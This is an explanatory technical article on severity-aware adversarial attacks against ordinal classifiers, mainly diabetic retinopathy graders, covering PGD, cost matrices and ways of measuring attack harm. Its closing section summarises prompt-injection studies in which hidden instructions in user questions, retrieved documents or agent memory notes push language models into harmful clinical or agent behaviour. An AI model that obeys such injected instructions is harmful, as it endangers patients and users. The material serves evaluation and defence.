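# Severity-aware adversarial attacks on classifiers whose labels are ordered or unequally costly

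## How adversarial attacks on classifiers work

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Most research on these attacks counts every wrong label as an equal success. In a severity-aware attack, the attacker also considers how serious each wrong label would be. Both kinds of attack use largely the same methods.

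Some classifiers grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, from a photograph of the back of the eye. Clinicians commonly use a five-step scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease). *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Bragança, Caliari et al., 2026) describes the signs of each grade. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillaries, define grade 1. Grade 2 has more lesions, but not enough for grade 3, where bleeding is widespread or the veins look abnormal. At grade 4, fragile new vessels grow or blood escapes in front of the retina. These labels are ordinal, which means that they have a natural order but the steps between them need not be equally large. Some mistakes between grades are also more harmful than others.

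### From image to label

The classifier takes the photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained five-grade classifiers on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. A neural network transforms these numbers, layer by layer, into one score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means stronger support for that class.

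The softmax function then turns the logits $z_0, \dots, z_4$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves order. Suppose a photograph of a grade 3 eye produces the logits −1, 0, 2, 3 and 1.5 for grades 0 to 4. The probabilities are then 0.011, 0.030, 0.222, 0.603 and 0.134, so the classifier correctly labels the photograph grade 3.

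### The perturbation budget

The definition of an attack limits how much the attacker can change the photograph, because an attacker without a limit could replace it with one of another patient's eye. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels as $y$. A second image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it any label other than $y$, its pixel values are valid, and its distance from $x$ is at most ε. The difference between the two images is the adversarial perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget.

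Distance needs a definition as well. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

Under the ℓ∞ norm, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each pixel may change by up to ε, and any number of pixels may change. A typical limit is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so this allows a shift of eight levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, so a few large changes can have the same norm as many small ones. A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known, and no norm matches human perception exactly.

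The changes can be very small. Carlini and Wagner altered only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level, and produced images that were misclassified by a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### A loss to climb

Whether the label is right or wrong is a yes-or-no matter, and that makes it a poor guide for a search. Most tiny changes to a pixel leave the label as it was, so the attacker cannot tell which of them helped. Attackers work instead with a loss, a smooth number that stands in for the error. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is also the standard loss for training classifiers:

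$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It grows as the probability of the true class $y$ shrinks. For the grade 3 photograph it is 0.51. The main alternative is the margin loss, which Croce and Hein credit to Carlini and Wagner:

$$M(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, here 2 − 3 = −1. Apart from ties, it is positive exactly when the classifier predicts the wrong label.

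Cross-entropy has no such threshold. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy may end up with a correctly classified image, even though a misclassified one lies within the budget. For example, with five grades, an image is classified correctly with a loss of 1.43 if the true grade has probability 0.24 and the other four have 0.19 each, but it is misclassified with a loss of only 0.80 if the true grade has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55.

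The search can also stall for a numerical reason. When a classifier is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the slope of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. PGD, the attack described next, was ineffective against this classifier until they divided all its logits by a constant, which restored the slope without changing any predicted label. The loss also matters in less extreme cases. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks, their strongest version of standard PGD left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

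### Projected gradient descent

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, is the workhorse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. It repeats one update:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_j + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_j, y))\big)$$

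Here $x_j$ is the image after $j$ steps, $y$ is the true class, $L$ is the chosen loss and α is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow another to change more. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value.

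To train their CIFAR-10 classifier, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight brightness levels and seven steps of two levels each. If a pixel starts at level 100 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the pixel's level goes back down. PGD can therefore correct course, unlike its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one step of size ε. Attackers usually begin PGD at a random point inside the budget and may run it several times.

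Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. Croce and Hein later qualified that view. They found that the loss often levels off too early when the step size is fixed, and that a version of PGD that adjusts its step size was usually a stronger attack.

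### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

The update above is an untargeted attack. It lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, and any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $k$ in advance and succeeds only if the classifier predicts $k$. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) gives the targeted version of the update, which replaces $y$ with $k$ and changes the plus sign to a minus.

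$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_j - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x_j, k))\big)$$

The attacker now changes the image to lower the cross-entropy for class $k$, which raises the probability of $k$. With a margin loss, the attacker instead increases $z_k - \max_{i \neq k} z_i$, which becomes positive once $k$ scores higher than every other class.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not every untargeted success reaches the chosen label. At the same ε, reaching a chosen wrong label is therefore at least as hard as reaching whichever wrong label is easiest. Carlini and Wagner tested three kinds of target: a random class, the class that proved easiest to reach, and the class that proved hardest. None of these choices depends on how much harm the wrong label would cause.

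### What the attacker knows

PGD uses gradients, and computing them normally requires access to the model itself. This makes PGD a white-box attack, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can typically only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or just the final label. Evaluators use white-box attacks to test the worst case because these attacks assume a very well-informed attacker.

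A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the altered images will fool the target too. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, which got 87.3% of unaltered images right. Seven steps of PGD on its own gradients cut accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the gradients came from a separately trained copy. It was 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images, so that attack had almost no effect.

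Targeted attacks are also harder than untargeted ones when the attacker can't see inside the model. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran two black-box attacks that read only the probabilities of an ImageNet classifier. The attacks succeeded on 43% and 81% of images when untargeted, and on 14% and 53% when aimed at a random wrong class. A random target among a thousand classes is often far from the true class, so the drop in success may well be smaller on a five-grade scale.

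### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training: at each step of training, the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

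where the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for model parameters θ that keep even that loss low.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It overstates the model's robustness when the attack is weak, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Certified robustness avoids this problem because it is a mathematical guarantee. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved forms of PGD, and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% below the published figure.

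Robustness is now usually measured with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at ε = 8/255. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the best reached 75.28%, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 classifier of Mądry and colleagues under a longer run of PGD. Hardening also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.59 percentage points relative to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

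Accuracy can understate how much adversarial training worsens a classifier's performance on retinal photographs. Ilanchezian and colleagues report 86.65% accuracy for their ordinary five-grade classifier and 83.69% for the adversarially trained one. But 24,627 of the 30,166 photographs in their test set are healthy, so a program that always answered "healthy" would score about 82%. Quadratic kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises errors more heavily the further they are from the true grade, fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

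### Two successes on one photograph

Two hypothetical attackers target the grade 3 eye from the earlier example, and each stays within the budget. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier with a softmax.

| Grade | Original: logit | Original: probability | Attack A: logit | Attack A: probability | Attack B: logit | Attack B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
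| 0 (none) | −1 | 0.011 | −1 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.222 | 2 | 0.204 | 2 | 0.204 |
| 3 (true) | 3 | 0.603 | 2 | 0.204 | 2 | 0.204 |
| 4 (proliferative) | 1.5 | 0.134 | 3 | 0.554 | −1 | 0.010 |

Attack A yields grade 4, one step above the true grade of 3. Attack B yields grade 0, so a patient with severe disease appears to have none. Both attacks count equally as successes under the untargeted definition, and they lower robust accuracy by the same amount.

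The two cases also have the same losses, with a cross-entropy of 1.59 and a margin of +1. Cross-entropy depends on the wrong classes only through a sum, and the margin only through a maximum, so swapping the logits of grades 0 and 4 changes neither loss. Tariolle and Yger describe the wrong classes as interchangeable under untargeted objectives, which is exactly true of these two losses.

Attacks on real retinopathy graders have been scored the same way. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) used EyePACS, a large collection of retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4. It measured attack strength by success rate and also checked image quality, since clinic staff would throw out a visibly damaged photograph.

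## What a wrong label costs when classes are ordered

Attacks A and B on the grade 3 photograph lower robust accuracy equally, although A changes the label to proliferative and B changes it to healthy. A cost matrix can distinguish the two errors. Its entry in row y and column k, C(y, k), is the cost of predicting class k when the true class is y. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, where C(y, y) = 0.

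The unit can be wasted time or the severity of an illness instead of money, as *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes. That paper also writes the table the other way round, with predictions in the rows and true classes in the columns, so anyone comparing matrices from different papers should check the order first.

### Four matrices for five grades

The simplest matrix charges 1 for every error. A second option is absolute distance, which charges the number of steps between the true and the predicted grade, |y − k|. Squared distance charges (y − k)², so large errors weigh much more. Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, give all three as standard examples. In each, the cost depends only on how many steps separate the two grades:

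| Matrix | Correct grade | 1 step off | 2 steps off | 3 steps off | 4 steps off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

These matrices are symmetric: mistaking a healthy eye for grade 4 costs the same as mistaking grade 4 for healthy. Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, argue that medicine often needs an asymmetric version. Over-grading may lead to unnecessary treatment, but under-grading can delay treatment that the patient needs. Their example charges 2 + 2d for over-grading by d steps and 4 + 4d for under-grading by d steps:

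| True grade | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The penalty for under-grading by one step is 8, the same as for over-grading by three. Dvora and colleagues set these penalties in advance to represent one possible set of priorities, so the penalties don't measure harm to patients.

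Attacks A and B each have a penalty of 1 when all errors are penalized equally. Their respective penalties are 1 and 3 under absolute distance, 1 and 9 under squared distance, and 4 and 16 under the asymmetric matrix.

Elkan points out that multiplying every entry of a cost matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, does not change the best decisions. Average costs from two different matrices are still not comparable, because their units differ.

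Costs also need a consistent baseline. Elkan's example is a matrix published with a German credit dataset, which assigns a bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever applied. Suppose the bank refuses one good and one bad customer and approves one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it approves four good customers instead, it gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the total costs under the matrix are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

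That matrix still leads to the right decision for any single applicant. Adding a constant to all the entries for one true class changes the expected cost of every option by the same amount, so the same option still has the lowest expected cost. The error appears only when comparing groups with different mixes of true classes. A disease matrix with zeros on the diagonal has the same limitation, since it assigns zero cost to a correctly graded grade 4 patient. Two attacks on the same photographs remain comparable, because neither changes the patients' disease.

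### Ordered, unordered and tree-structured labels

*Ord-MAP criterion* (Delgado, 2025) contrasts unordered labels, such as car brands and job types, with ordinal ones, such as survey answers from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Mistakes between unordered labels can also have unequal costs, but those costs can't be inferred from the labels alone.

Other labels form a tree, with dog and cat under animals and lorry under vehicles. A natural cost is the number of levels up to the smallest group that contains both classes: 1 for dog and cat, 2 for dog and lorry, and 2 for cat and lorry. In such a tree, the two largest of the three costs among any three classes are always equal. Under absolute distance, grades 0, 1 and 2 have costs of 1, 1 and 2, so no tree of this kind can reproduce the scale. A tree also has no equivalent of over-grading and under-grading.

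Splitting an ordinal scale into groups, for example grades 0–1 and grades 2–4, discards information. Mistaking grade 2 for grade 1 then counts the same as mistaking grade 4 for grade 0, and mistaking grade 4 for grade 2 does not count at all. Experiments on class groups therefore show whether errors cross an important boundary, but show much less about how far the predicted grade is from the true one.

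### Four meanings of "worst class"

"The worst class" can mean four things, which do not always refer to the same class. *SLACE*, by Nachmani, Genossar and colleagues, uses the example of a system that rates a child's risk of maltreatment at home as none, low, moderate, high or critical, and notes that a rating of "no risk" may lead the authorities to drop a case. Suppose that wrongly dropping a case does more harm than any false alarm. The last row of the table assumes a classifier that gives its lowest probability to "high" for one child and to "low" for another.

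| Meaning of "worst" | True class: low risk | True class: high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of a fixed order of desirability | Critical | Critical |
| Farthest from the truth | Critical | None |
| Highest cost | None | None |
| Lowest model score | High | Low |

Severity-aware attacks are about the consequences of errors, so "worst-ranked class" here means the wrong class with the most severe consequences for the given true class, unless otherwise stated. This can differ from the class farthest from the truth. For the child at low risk, the label with the most severe consequences is only one step from the true one, while the farthest label is three steps away. It can also differ from the class at the bottom of a fixed order, which is the same for every child, and from the class with the lowest score, which depends on the classifier and can change with retraining even when the consequences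 of every error stay the same.

### The label with the lowest expected cost

A cost matrix also changes which label a careful user should choose when no one is attacking. The classifier does not know the true class and supplies only probabilities. If the user acts on label k, the average cost over the possible true classes is

$$R(k \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, C(y, k)$$

and Elkan's rule is to choose the k for which this is smallest. This is the minimum-expected-cost prediction. It can differ from the most probable class: as Elkan notes, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

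A classifier might give a photograph probabilities of 0.40, 0.12, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.18 for grades 0 to 4. The table shows the resulting expected cost of each label, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

| Label | Equal cost | Absolute distance | Squared distance | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 1.64 | 5.20 | 8.96 |
| 1 | 0.88 | **1.44** | 2.92 | 7.68 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.48 | **2.64** | 6.64 |
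| 3 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 4.36 | **5.76** |
| 4 | 0.82 | 2.36 | 8.08 | 6.36 |

Under the asymmetric matrix, for instance, the expected cost of label 3 is 0.40 × 8 + 0.12 × 6 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.18 × 8 = 5.76. Grade 0 is the most probable, but each matrix leads to a different label from the same probabilities.

Under equal cost, the expected cost of label k is 1 − p(k), so the most probable class is always best. Under absolute distance, moving the label up from k to k + 1 increases the error by one step if the true grade is k or lower, and reduces it by one step if the true grade is higher. If F(k) is the total probability of grades up to k, the expected cost changes by F(k) − (1 − F(k)) = 2F(k) − 1. This change is negative while F(k) is below 0.5, so the best label is the first grade where F(k) reaches 0.5, which is the median. Here F(0) is 0.40 and F(1) is 0.52, so the median is grade 1. Under squared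 distance, the best label is the grade nearest the mean. The mean here is 1.64, so that is grade 2.

If the penalty is a for each step of under-grading and b for each step of over-grading, the threshold moves from 0.5 to a/(a + b) by the same argument. When a is twice b, the threshold is two thirds, and grade 3 is the first grade in this example whose cumulative probability passes it. Dvora and colleagues' matrix also has a fixed penalty for any error, so this threshold is not exact for it, though it gives the same grade here.

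Delgado proves the median result and compares the median with the most probable class on five real datasets, including records of heart disease and Parkinson's disease. The median reduced the average distance from the truth on some of them. In simulations, the advantage grew as the probabilities became more spread out. That makes sense, because a class with more than half of the probability is both the most probable class and the median. These results assume that the probabilities are reliable, but an attacker can change them.

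### Putting the order into training

Elkan recommends training a classifier in the ordinary way and applying the costs when choosing the label. Researchers in ordinal classification usually build the order into training instead. Fathony and colleagues describe older methods in which the model computes a single number and learns thresholds that divide its range into grades, and others that split the task into a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the grade higher than 2?"

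Another approach is to use soft labels, which spread the target probability over neighbouring grades instead of giving it all to the true grade, as ordinary cross-entropy training does. Each grade's share shrinks with its distance from the true grade, in one common version in proportion to $e^{-\alpha|y-k|}$. With α = 1, the targets for a grade 3 photograph are about 0.03, 0.07, 0.19, 0.52 and 0.19.

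Dvora and colleagues put the cost matrix into the loss itself and call the result Ordinal Cross-Entropy (OCE). They divide the matrix by its largest entry and set the diagonal to 1, which gives a matrix P of weights. The loss for one photograph is

$$\mathrm{OCE}(x, y) = -P(y,y)\log p_y - \sum_{k \neq y} P(y,k)\log(1 - p_k)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The other terms penalize probability assigned to wrong grades, weighted by each grade's cost. Attacks A and B both have a cross-entropy of 1.59, but with the asymmetric weights, A has an OCE of 1.87 and B has an OCE of 2.35.

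The measured benefit of OCE is modest. Dvora and colleagues trained three network designs on APTOS 2019, a set of 3,662 graded retinal photographs. Under the asymmetric matrix, replacing plain cross-entropy with OCE lowered the average cost from 1.883 to 1.755 on one network, from 1.900 to 1.860 on another and from 2.068 to 2.054 on the third. A version of soft labels did slightly better than OCE on the first network, at 1.742. In a separate test with a symmetric matrix, plain cross-entropy beat OCE on one of the three networks.

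The comparison also omits an obvious competitor, Elkan's rule applied to the models trained with plain cross-entropy. Those models have the same accuracy in the symmetric and asymmetric tests, which indicates that the researchers did not adjust the models' predicted labels to the costs. Elkan's rule would have done so without retraining, and it might have closed part or all of the gap.

A loss that uses costs can rise even when the probability-weighted cost falls. Nachmani and colleagues propose a requirement, called ordinal monotonicity, that moving probability from a distant class to one closer to the true class should always lower the loss. OCE can violate it. Suppose a grade 3 photograph has probabilities of 0.3 for grade 1, 0.6 for grade 2 and 0.1 for grade 3. Moving 0.1 from grade 1 to grade 2 lowers the probability-weighted cost from 8.4 to 8.0 but raises OCE from 2.88 to 2.92, because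 the logarithm heavily penalizes very high confidence in a single wrong grade. Nachmani and colleagues designed their own loss, SLACE, to meet the requirement.

Ordinal training can also bias a model toward the middle grades. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi, 2025) explains that losses based on distance favor these cautious predictions because a middle grade is never very far from the truth. With grades 0 to 4, a prediction of 2 is at most two steps off, while 0 can be four steps off.

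The word "adversarial" has a different meaning in part of this literature. Fathony, Bashiri and Ziebart (2017), in *Adversarial Surrogate Losses for Ordinal Regression*, train a predictor to do well against the worst-case distribution of labels consistent with chosen statistics of the training data. The adversary never alters an input, so good results with this method are not evidence that a classifier resists perturbed images.

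### Why the error rate does not reveal the harm

Assigning different costs to different errors assumes that some errors have worse consequences than others. If all errors were equally harmful, the cost matrix should give them equal costs, and the error rate would capture everything that matters about them. It is hard to dispute that errors in disease grading differ in their consequences, though the exact costs are debatable.

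The argument also assumes that an attacker can choose among errors. Without an attacker, the error rate is often an acceptable guide to harm, because most mistakes are small. *CLOC* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) observes that confusion between neighbouring ranks is common in ordinal classification. Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi add that the boundaries between neighbouring classes are often ambiguous, so some one-step "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels. If an attacker prefers large errors, we can no longer assume that most mistakes are small. The attacker has this choice only if more than one wrong label can be reached within the perturbation budget, which has to be tested by experiment and can vary from image to image.

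If both premises hold, the error rate leaves the harm undetermined. Suppose two attackers each alter 100 photographs of grade 3 eyes and each succeed on 40. All the successes of one attacker are labels of grade 4, and all those of the other are labels of grade 0. Robust accuracy is 60% in both cases. Under the asymmetric matrix, severity per success is 4 for the first attacker and 16 for the second, and mean attack cost is 1.6 and 6.4. More generally, if a share e of the images ends up with a wrong label,

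$$e \cdot c_{\min} \le \text{mean attack cost} \le e \cdot c_{\max}$$

where $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest costs of an error for the true class. The error rate therefore fixes the harm only to within a factor of $c_{\max}/c_{\min}$. This factor is 4 for grade 3 under the asymmetric matrix, 9 under squared distance and 1 under equal cost.

### Would full robustness make costs unnecessary?

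Developers can limit costly errors by making a classifier resist all errors. Because every costly error is also an error, an attacker can cause costly errors on at most a share 1 − r of the images if the classifier's exact robust accuracy is r. At 100% robust accuracy, the attacker could cause none, whatever the cost matrix.

Current classifiers are far from that point. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 75%, and results are lower on tasks with more categories. In Bunzel's comparison, the best result on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, is 44.78% at the same budget of 8/255. On ImageNet it is 62.12% at half that budget. These are the top entries on RobustBench, whose newest model dates from 2024. The ImageNet classifier fails on the remaining 37.88% of images, and it misclassifies 21.20% of all images even without an attack. Robust accuracy does not measure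 how serious these errors are, so anywhere from none to all of them could be serious.

Even that upper limit is not guaranteed, because these figures come from AutoAttack and are neither exact nor certified. Robustness to every error also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard is 12.20 percentage points less accurate on them than the best ordinary classifier. A developer may therefore prefer to protect mainly against the most serious errors.

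### Ranks do not fix distances

A more serious difficulty is that the order of the classes does not determine the numbers in a cost matrix. Absolute distance treats every step between adjacent classes as equal, often without justification. Pitawela and colleagues compare confusing two kinds of benign tumour with confusing pre-cancerous and cancerous tissue, which could change the treatment. In age estimation, they single out the boundary between minors and adults for its legal consequences.

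Some researchers let the training data determine the spacing between classes. Pitawela and colleagues learn a separate margin, or minimum gap, for each pair of neighbouring classes, while Nachmani and colleagues calculate distances from the number of examples in and between two classes. Neither quantity measures harm. A learned margin reflects how hard two classes are to separate, although developers can also enforce a larger margin at a boundary they consider critical. Distances based on class counts depend on how many examples of each class the collectors included. The formula of Nachmani and colleagues puts grade 1 in APTOS closer to grade 2 than to grade 0 because the dataset contains 1,805 photographs of healthy eyes. If the collectors had kept only 300 of those, grade 1 would be closer to grade 0, but a missed case would harm the patient just as much.

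Two attacks can sometimes be ranked by harm without assigning distances between grades. Suppose that each succeeds on 40 of 100 photographs of grade 4 eyes. The first produces 30 labels of grade 3 and 10 of grade 2. The second produces 10 of grade 3, 10 of grade 2 and 20 of grade 0. The second attack therefore causes 30 errors of two or more steps and 20 of three or more, while the first causes 10 and 0. Because every error is an under-grading, the second attack does more harm under any cost matrix that penalizes larger errors in the same direction more heavily.

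The order of the grades does not determine which of two errors is worse when they go in opposite directions. For a grade 3 eye, whether grade 0 or grade 4 is the worse label depends on how harmful under-grading is compared with over-grading. Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge this, and an evaluator can then test whether the ranking of attacks changes under other plausible cost matrices. Elkan notes that the cost of approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the amount, and the cost of a wrong label may likewise differ between patients with the same true grade.

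### Attackers with other priorities

The attacker may not share the defender's view of which errors are worst. Someone who wants to harm patients would prefer to make severe disease look absent. A dishonest clinic that wants to bill an insurer for unnecessary treatment would exaggerate the disease instead, by getting the grade 3 eye classified as grade 4.

This requires one matrix for what the attacker wants and another for the damage to the defender. The defender can find an upper limit on the damage without knowing the attacker's matrix. For each image, let W be the greatest damage, by the defender's matrix, from any label that an attacker can produce within the budget. Attackers with different aims still have to choose from the same labels, so the damage cannot exceed W. In the example, if grades 0 and 4 are both within reach, W is 16, but the dishonest clinic causes damage of 4.

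This limit is only as reliable as the search for the worst label and the matrix. The asymmetric matrix gives over-grading a low penalty because it measures risk to the patient. An insurer that used it to estimate its losses from fraud would underestimate them, since unnecessary treatment may cost the insurer far more than that penalty suggests.

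## Why attacks that accept any error often cause mild ones

An untargeted attack pushes the classifier's prediction toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. That class is usually similar to the true one, and confusing similar classes often does little harm. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed on nearly every image and still do less damage than an attack that rarely succeeds but targets severe errors. To compare the two, an evaluator has to measure how often each attack succeeds separately from how severe the resulting errors are.

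### Four measures of an attack

Suppose an evaluator attacks n images that the classifier labels correctly, and s of them end up with a wrong label. The success rate is s/n. Severity per success is the average cost of the s errors. Mean attack cost divides the same total cost by all n images, so failed attacks count as zero:

$$\text{mean attack cost} = \text{success rate} \times \text{severity per success}$$

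*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the risk of an attack as the same kind of product, success probability times severity. The three measures can disagree completely, as with these hypothetical attacks on the same 100 images:

| Attack | Successes | Success rate | Severity per success | Mean attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | **90%** | 1 | 0.90 |
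| 2 | 30 | 30% | 4 | **1.20** |
| 3 | 15 | 15% | **5** | 0.75 |

Severity per success can mislead. An attack that fails on 99 images but makes one severe case look healthy gets a very high value. Two attacks may also succeed on different images, so the difference in severity may come from the images. Mean attack cost avoids both problems because it covers the same images for every attack, but its ranking depends on the exact costs. If an expert lowered the cost of attack 2's errors from 4 to 2.5, attack 2's mean would drop to 0.75, below attack 1's.

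The fourth measure is the highest cost reachable for each image, the W that limits the damage from attackers with any aim:

$$W(x, y) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} C(y, f(x'))$$

Here f(x′) is the label that the classifier gives to the altered image. An evaluator can estimate W by taking the cost of the costliest error that any attack found on each image. Suppose attack 3 succeeded only on images where attack 2 also did, and attack 2 only where attack 1 did. The costliest errors are then 15 of cost 5, 15 of cost 4 and 60 of cost 1, an average of 1.95. If the attacks' successes overlapped as little as possible, the average would be 2.5. Both figures are above the 1.2 of the best single attack. The true average of W could be higher still, because a better search might find costlier errors.

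If the test includes images that the classifier already gets wrong, the evaluator should subtract the harm of the original error. When the classifier has mistaken a grade 3 eye for a healthy one, an attack that changes the prediction to grade 2 reduces the harm. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, subtract a similar baseline for AI agents that keep notes between tasks. Their attacker alters one note, and they measure the increase in the agent's task loss on a scale from 0 to 1. When they picked alterations by success rate, success was 17.8 percentage points higher than with random picks, but the increase in loss was only 0.013 larger. When they picked by damage, the increase in loss was 0.100 larger than with random picks.

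Some researchers without a cost matrix use the similarity between labels to measure severity instead. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) averages the path similarity between wrong and true labels, which reflects how close two concepts are in a tree of meanings. Like other tree-based measures, path similarity doesn't distinguish under-grading from over-grading.

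### Counting severe outcomes separately

An evaluator who can't justify exact costs for errors can still count the errors above a severity threshold. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) does this for language models that answer clinical questions. The attacker hides instructions in the user's question (direct injection) or in a document the system retrieves (indirect injection). Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 4, where 2 is a moderate problem that could mislead, 3 is a serious one that could cause harm, and 4 is a critical or catastrophic one.

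Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful if the rating is 2 or higher, and report ratings of 3 or higher separately. The difference between the two rates is the share of answers rated exactly 2. Results without any added defence include:

| Model | Direct: 2 or higher | Direct: 3 or higher | Indirect: 2 or higher | Indirect: 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
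| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen and Llama have the same success rate under indirect injection, 38 of 64 cases. Only one of Qwen's failures was severe, compared with 24 of Llama's.

A defence can raise the attack success rate while lowering the rate of severe outcomes, or vice versa. On MedGemma-4B, a filter for retrieved text raised the indirect success rate from 64.1% to 65.6% but cut severe outcomes from 21.9% to 18.8%. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, saw the reverse in an agent that handles email and files. On GPT-4o mini, a defence called spotlighting lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the top two of seven severity levels rose from one to three. With about 50 episodes per condition, that rise could easily be chance.

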